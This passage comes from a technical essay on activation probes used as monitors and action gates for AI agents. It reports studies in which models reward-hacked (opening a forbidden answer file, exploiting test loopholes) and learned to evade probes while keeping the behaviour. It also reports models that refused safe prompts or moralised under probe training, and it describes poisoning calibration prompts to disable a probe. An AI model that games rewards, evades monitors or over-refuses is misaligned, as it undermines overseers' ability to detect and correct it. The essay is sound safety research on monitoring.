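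The labels may be part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check them, and about a quarter changed. Some of the supposed lies may have been confusion or a habit of agreeing with the user, in which case the detectors had no single concept to learn. Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap between prompted and trained lies. But across 31 models, all four of their detectors improved on prompted lies as the models became more capable.

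The favourable and unfavourable results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. McKenzie and colleagues reported an average AUROC above 0.91 on out-of-distribution data as a success, while Fomin reported 0.912 on datasets held out of training as a failure. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the main difference is the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models that need far more compute to run, while Fomin compared the probes with their own near-perfect scores on data similar to their training data. Fomin's probes also beat several text classifiers on indirect and agentic attacks at the same false positive rate.

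Probe accuracy under distribution shift also varies by concept. Whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on its subject, which is clear from the text. But "lie" and "attack" each cover many kinds of behaviour that have little in common on the surface. A rule that relies on such a broad concept needs a separate test for each kind of behaviour that matters.

### After a model update

Several researchers tested in 2026 whether a probe still works after its model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmfulness, high stakes, private information and refusals on two open models, then kept the probes fixed while changing the models. Quantization alone rarely lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more, doing so in only 1.9% of 840 comparisons.

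Fine-tuning was much more damaging. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons. With QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model, it fell by that much in 54%. Some probes were also much more fragile than others. Across all updates, the private-information probe had a drop of this size in 57% of comparisons, and the refusal probe in only 8%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that standard probes on a small Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after LoRA and QLoRA updates, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

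Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed in 18 tests on 16 public updates. The first nine tests were mostly of updates that turned a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, and the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the worst case, it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006. The other nine tests were mostly of later updates to chat models. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by at least half in one, the Mistral example above. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

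In these tests the AUROC barely changed, whereas Duan often found large drops. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan reported on six layers in each model. At other layers, Shire and Kim's AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. Duan's probes also had fewer training examples and read only the last token of the prompt, which could have made them more fragile.

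Strict thresholds were less stable than loose ones. With a target of 1%, the false positive rate doubled or halved in 11 of the 18 tests, compared with 6 at a target of 5%. This is a problem for agents on long tasks, which need false positive rates far below 1%. Safety training can be particularly disruptive. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions.

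A validation condition therefore has to require testing each new model version at the actual threshold. A check that the AUROC is still high would have passed all 18 of Shire and Kim's cases.

### Better data and realigned activations

Adding labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used is often the best way to restore its accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets. With more, the probes outperformed the strongest prompted language model. The original synthetic data remained useful even with 256 such examples. A company whose agent reads invoices should therefore collect invoices with planted instructions, even if it already has thousands of malicious emails.

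Adding variety to the training data for its own sake has worked less well. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on more types of lie, but this didn't help them detect new types. Kramár and colleagues' probes still missed many multi-turn attacks after training on some. Fomin tried reweighting examples, balancing the classes, removing the directions that identify datasets, and adversarial training, but none of these closed the gap on datasets left out of training.

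After a model update, the operator may be able to keep the old probe by translating the new activations into the old form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a matrix A so that

A·x_new ≈ x_old.

The old probe then takes A·x_new as input. In one set of experiments, this repaired all 111 cases where the update had damaged a probe, with repair defined as restoring at least half the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. The method requires a copy of the old model or its saved activations.

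Realigning the activations doesn't necessarily repair the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it, the AUROC stayed high, but with one way of fitting A, the false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. With another, it was off by that much in a third to two-thirds of tests. The operator should therefore set the threshold again after realignment.

### Recalibrating the threshold

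After a model update, an operator can recalibrate a probe by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold near the tenth-highest score, so that about 1% of the prompts score above it. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method needs no new labels because the stored prompts are already labeled.

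Recalibration corrects the false positive rate but doesn't guarantee a good detection rate. After recalibration, the probes in those nine tests caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts. When the inputs change, such as from emails to invoices, the operator needs harmless examples of the new kind to recalibrate.

An attacker who can alter the stored prompts can disable the probe. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful prompts that scored very high. Those ten had the highest scores, which raised the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

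Recalibrating on unlabelled live traffic avoids the need for a stored set but can miss more attacks when attacks become more common. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of all traffic, and the share of attacks then rises from 1% to 5%. Recalibrating to flag 1% again raises the threshold when the operator needs to flag more. In Shire and Kim's test of this problem, detection on one dataset fell from roughly 40% before the model update to between 21% and 23%.

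It also helps to keep labelled harmful prompts from every important category, because harmless prompts can't show whether a probe has become worse at detecting harmful ones. In one experiment, an attacker who controlled the update made the probe miss many more harmful prompts in one category. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category caught the change, but the AUROC check and a check on harmless scores did not.

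### Detecting a shift

A shift detector warns the operator that scores or inputs have changed. Shire and Kim's version estimates the new false positive rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts. If their mean is μ and their standard deviation is σ₁, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the estimated rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ₁),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Suppose the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, with T at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimate becomes 6.4%, and the operator knows to recalibrate.

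The detector raises an alarm when the estimate at least doubles or halves. Across many layers in the first group of updates, it caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much and correctly raised no alarm in 90% of the others. A check on AUROC caught only 2%. A statistical test for any change in the scores caught 97%, but also raised an alarm in nearly half the cases where the threshold was still usable. A detector for a gate should therefore test whether the threshold still works, since many changes in the data do no harm.

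Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect one at a time than in groups. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared detectors on aerial photographs from different collections. Detectors that examined 16, 32 or 64 images together generally worked better with more images, but they could not run until all the images had arrived. Detectors for single images usually took less than a millisecond, but in one comparison they wrongly flagged 83% to 88% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

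Language model activations may behave differently, but an action gate faces the same trade-off. It can't hold a payment until 63 more arrive to fill a batch. A batch detector could still alert the operator that today's payments look different from last month's, and the gate could then send them all to a stronger check until someone has tested the probe on the new kind of payment.

### What conformal guarantees assume

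The conformal threshold described earlier, which gives a new harmful call a 5% chance of getting through, depends on exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the past scores and the new one is the same in any order.

A shift breaks this assumption, and the damage depends on how far the scores have moved. Let d be the largest difference in probability that the old and new harmful calls give to any set of scores. If the calls are independent,

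Pr(new harmful call gets through) ≤ 0.05 + d.

If d is 0.3, the miss rate could reach 35%. To estimate d, the operator needs examples of harmful calls of the new kind, and with enough of them it could set a new threshold instead.

Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate across all harmful calls. If 90% of harmful calls involve emails and 10% involve invoices, a probe that misses none of the email calls and half of the invoice calls has an overall miss rate of 5%. The operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of call. A 5% guarantee for each kind would need at least 19 harmful examples of that kind, and with only 19, the threshold would have to be the lowest of their scores.

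Shire and Kim point out that scores from before a model update may not satisfy exchangeability. Harmless prompts from current traffic could satisfy it if the operator scores them with the updated model, which would allow a guarantee on false alarms. A guarantee on misses is harder to obtain because it requires examples of current attacks, and attackers have good reason to keep changing their methods.

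### Reviewing what the probe did not flag

Random review can find misses without any assumption about how the data has changed. Take OpenAI's 5% sample of unflagged traffic, and suppose that 20 harmful cases slip past the probes in a month, each with an independent 5% chance of selection. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The sample would therefore contain none of the 20 misses more than a third of the time, so finding none is weak reassurance. The chance of selecting none falls below 5% only if there are at least 59 misses.

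To estimate the number of misses, the operator multiplies the number found by 20. The estimate is right on average but very imprecise when misses are rare. With 20 real misses, its standard deviation is √(20 × 0.95 / 0.05), or about 19.5. A single month could easily give an estimate of 0 or 40, so the operator should combine several months of data, as long as the model and the traffic don't change much over that time.

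The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful case. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 56%. The sampling method matters even more. If all 20 misses occur in one long agent session and the system selects whole sessions, the chance is only 5%.

An operator can improve its chance of finding misses by concentrating the same amount of review on unfamiliar traffic. Suppose invoices are new and make up 10% of the traffic, and all 20 misses involve invoices. If the operator uses half of the 5% review budget on invoices, it reviews a quarter of them and has a 99.7% chance of selecting at least one miss. The other half should still go to a random sample of everything else, in case the shift is somewhere the operator didn't expect.

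## What happens when training depends on a probe

Probe scores can shift by accident, when the inputs change or a developer updates the model for other reasons. They can also shift because training rewards a low score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. If a gate blocks an action because the probe score is high, the attempt usually fails and gets no reward. The gate then affects what the model learns, even if the developer installed it only for safety.

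Suppose a developer trains the refund agent with a reward of 1 for each customer ticket it closes. In 100 attempts, the agent writes 40 honest emails, half of which close the ticket, and 60 that falsely claim the refund went out. A gate with a knowing-falsehood probe blocks 54 of the false emails, and the other six close their tickets. An honest email earns 0.5 on average and a false one earns 0.1, so training favours honesty. But training also makes emails like those six more likely. If the share of false emails that pass the gate rises from 10% to more than 50%, a false email earns more on average than an honest one.

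Training can therefore lower the probe's score in two ways. The agent may stop writing false emails, which is what the developer wants. Or it may keep writing them while its activations change so that the probe gives them a low score, which makes the probe an unreliable signal for the gate.

### What the argument assumes

Training depends on a probe only if a refusal affects the reward. OpenAI's alerts on frontier training runs don't affect the reward because they don't block anything. Anthropic's blocking classifier could affect it, so Anthropic modified the version it uses in training.

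The forbidden behaviour also has to earn reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on coding problems with a loophole in the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems. On easier problems it did so in only 60% of runs, probably because honest solutions earned reward more often.

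The probe's misses must have something in common that training can reinforce. If the six false emails passed the gate by chance, the share that passed would stay at about 10% however long training lasted. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at random in a fixed share of cases. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once training depends on it.

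Finally, activations must be able to change while the behaviour persists. Libon and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, when they trained models to lower the score of a fixed harmfulness probe. The probe's penalty fell to zero, but a separate judge still rated the answers above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

This can all happen without the model intending to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward. A model that has earned many rewards from a shortcut might even stop representing it as dishonest. A deception probe would then give a low reading while working correctly, and the shortcut would still do just as much harm.

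### Telling the outcomes apart

A falling score is consistent with both outcomes, so the developer needs other evidence. The most direct evidence is a count of how often the behaviour occurs, made without using the probe. For the refund agent, this means comparing its emails with the bank's records.

To find out whether the activations have changed, the developer can run the same stored text through the model as it was before and after training:

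drift = score after training − score before training.

The words are identical, so any difference comes from the model. Ordinary training causes some drift too, so the developer needs a comparison model trained without the probe.

A third test is to fit a new probe to the trained model. If the new probe detects the concept well where the old one fails, the information is still in the activations and the old probe is out of date. This test doesn't show whether the behaviour has stopped.

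### Four kinds of dependence

A probe exerts the most pressure when it is used as a reward, because its score affects the reward for every attempt. If the score affects only the reward, training makes low-scoring attempts more likely. Training may also adjust the weights directly to change the model's activations, so that the same text would get a lower score.

A gate left on during training acts as a coarser reward, because an attempt loses its reward when an action is blocked but isn't penalized for a score just under the threshold. The developer can reduce the pressure to score under the threshold by dropping blocked attempts from training instead of counting them as failures. Wong and colleagues did this with a probe and found no drift on identical text, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

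Dropping the blocked attempts protects the probe but also removes the penalty that made lying a bad strategy. In the refund example, after the developer drops the 54 blocked emails, the six remaining false ones receive an average reward of 1, while the honest ones still receive 0.5.

A developer might instead save 20 checkpoints and release the one with the lowest average probe score. Choosing once among 20 applies much less pressure than thousands of weight updates, but it still favours checkpoints that the probe scores too low. If all 20 were equally dishonest and their scores differed only by random measurement error, the lowest score would be about 1.9 standard deviations too low on average. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh test sample would correct for random error in the first sample, but not for a probe that consistently scores that checkpoint too low. Libon and colleagues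 selected checkpoints by measured behaviour, so they didn't test selection by probe score.

A probe used only after training ends does not affect the training of the model it monitors. It can still affect the training of the next model, for example if the developer trains that model on the gate's logs and marks every blocked call as a failure. A developer who keeps retraining until the alarms stop is also selecting models by their probe scores.

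### Goodfire's study of probes as rewards

The strongest evidence that a probe can improve behaviour through training comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the instructions prohibited the model from opening it. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on the first try and 0.9 on the second.

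The researchers took the highest probe score in each attempt, M, and compared it with the scores of the other attempts in a group of 32. They then changed the ordinary reward r to

r′ = r − 0.4 × (M − mean of M) / (standard deviation of M).

Suppose the model opens the file and answers correctly on the first try, with a probe score two standard deviations above the mean. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.2. If it instead answers honestly on the second try, with a score one standard deviation below the mean, its reward rises from 0.9 to 1.3. The reward changes by 0.4 for each standard deviation from the mean, and the researchers reduced this factor when rewards within a group varied little.

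With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the probe penalty, that share fell almost to zero, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations didn't help. Filtering the training data to exclude every attempt in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

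The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the model hadn't trained on and which also came with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts, the ordinarily trained model in 99%, and the probe-trained models in at most 0.4%. The probe-trained models solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the original.

These results measure the model's behaviour, specifically how often it opened the file. The researchers also tested the original probe on stored transcripts. When the score affected only the reward, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to between 87% and 90%. When training also acted directly on the activations, it fell to 57%, even though the cheating had stopped. A training run can therefore produce the behaviour the developer wants while making the original probe unreliable. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97% to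 98% at every checkpoint.

Fel and colleagues describe the original probe as "largely reliable" when training doesn't act directly on the activations. That is generous for an action gate, because the probe's average accuracy falls from 98% to between 87% and 90%, which raises its error rate from 2% to between 10% and 13%. Some of the fall may come from ordinary training.

The high rate of honest solutions also calls for caution, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. The model could earn full marks by learning that pattern instead of opening the file. This wasn't forbidden, but it was a shortcut that remained after the probe had removed another.

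Opening a file leaves a record, so a simple log could have caught this cheating without a probe. A probe would be more useful for cheating that leaves no record, but these experiments hardly test for that kind. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes the cheating in its training runs as often "lazy and obvious", and says that more hidden cheating almost never arose.

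It is also unclear whether the results will hold for the largest models. The tested models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026). Fel told TIME that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would help, but the paper leaves the question open.

### When the probe supplies the whole reward

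In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a harmfulness score as the entire reward and a separate penalty to preserve their general abilities. The score was computed by running the answers through an unchanged copy of each original model. A separate judge's harmfulness rating fell from about 0.70 to 0.01. The original probe's AUROC on the trained models' activations fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84 on one and 0.85 on the other.

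The unchanged copy helps because training can alter the activations that determine the reward only by changing the text. But using the copy requires running a second model, and the copy can't represent anything that only the trained model has learned, such as a hidden goal.

The models still learned unhelpful ways to score well. At the selected checkpoints, they refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts. With longer training, their answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also scored low for harm.

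Direct training on the activations did much more damage to the original probe. After 400 updates, its AUROC on one model was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones, while newly fitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. But in the run with the unchanged copy, the original probe kept working even though the direction representing harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees. A developer should therefore measure the probe's accuracy after training rather than infer it from the rotation.

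Goodfire's earlier study, *Features as Rewards*, likewise reports that a probe used to reduce false statements remained usable as a monitor. Independent replication would make both results more convincing.

### Why other results are less favourable

Wong and colleagues used a probe to penalise cheating during training, but found that most of their runs still ended in cheating. The model first moved towards forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, the probe's scores on identical text also fell, although the probe affected only the reward.

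Differences between the probes may explain part of the disagreement with Goodfire. Wong and colleagues trained theirs on data from outside the coding task. A probe trained on cheating from the task itself suppressed the behaviour much better, though its scores on identical text still fell by 0.32 in new runs. The source of the training data can't be the whole explanation, because one of Goodfire's directions came from unrelated software tasks and also worked. The models also differed, and Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps, while Goodfire's final probe comparison on the number puzzles came at step 150. Fel and colleagues warn that a probe that still works after a short run can stop working with longer training.

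The word "monitorable" also causes confusion, because training can leave a model monitorable with a new probe but not with the original one. Libon and colleagues got much better behaviour when they updated the probe after every change to the model. On a test of honesty under pressure, one model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes fitted afterwards had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, which is why the paper's title says that monitorability survives. But when Fel and colleagues tried the same approach, the AUROC of the original harmfulness probe fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on one model and 0.52 on the other.

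Libon and colleagues' method also had odd side effects. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. At the selected checkpoints, the models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and a large share of their answers were disrupted text. Such answers might score well on a harmfulness probe, but they would be useless in an agent.

### Safeguards and their costs

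Leaving the gate's probe out of training avoids the pressure, but harmful actions can happen during training too, as OpenAI's September breach showed. Ordinary containment is a better first barrier during training. A training environment without an internet connection or real access keys can block an action without consulting the probe, so the model isn't rewarded for a low probe score. Such an environment is less realistic, though, because some tasks need outside services. Goodfire also proposes using alarms to find and repair environments that reward cheating. The score would still influence training, but it wouldn't be part of the reward.

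If training has to use a probe, the developer can keep other probes out of training and use them to check the final model. This takes little compute, but the held-out probes need their own labelled examples. If the developer uses their scores to choose a checkpoint, those probes become part of the training process.

Held-out monitors can also fail together with the one used in training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of a language-model judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Those monitors read text, but Fel and colleagues found a similar problem with probes. When they trained directly against a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. An alarm from a held-out probe is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety.

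Refitting a probe after training requires labelled examples, a new threshold and a new test for every model version. The examples should include attempts by the trained model, because a probe fitted only to old transcripts may recognise only the old forms of cheating. Even a refitted probe may miss the concept if it is linear. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments on an image model, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59 for a concept, while a more flexible probe scored above 0.98. However, more flexible probes need stricter controls against memorising their examples.

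Refitting the probe during training also carries the risk that the network will come to encode the concept in a form a linear probe can't detect. Fel and colleagues saw this in a small artificial network when they repeatedly removed the direction that encoded a concept and updated that direction often. Libon and colleagues didn't see it in their language models, but a developer should still fit the gate's probe after the last weight update.

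Independent checks of a model's behaviour are the most informative safeguard when the truth can be established. The developer has to build tasks with known answers and run enough attempts to find rare failures. This works well for checking whether a model opened a file or made a false claim about a refund, but much less well for detecting hidden intentions, which are the main reason to want a probe.

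Finding and interpreting the internal patterns also takes work. Naomi Saphra, a Boston University researcher who commented on Goodfire's manuscript, told TIME that the method's practical use will depend partly on whether the improvements justify that effort.

The validation condition for an action gate should record whether the probe influenced training, including through the choice of checkpoint. If it did, the rule should block consequential actions until someone has refitted the probe, set a new threshold and compared its readings with behaviour measured by other means.
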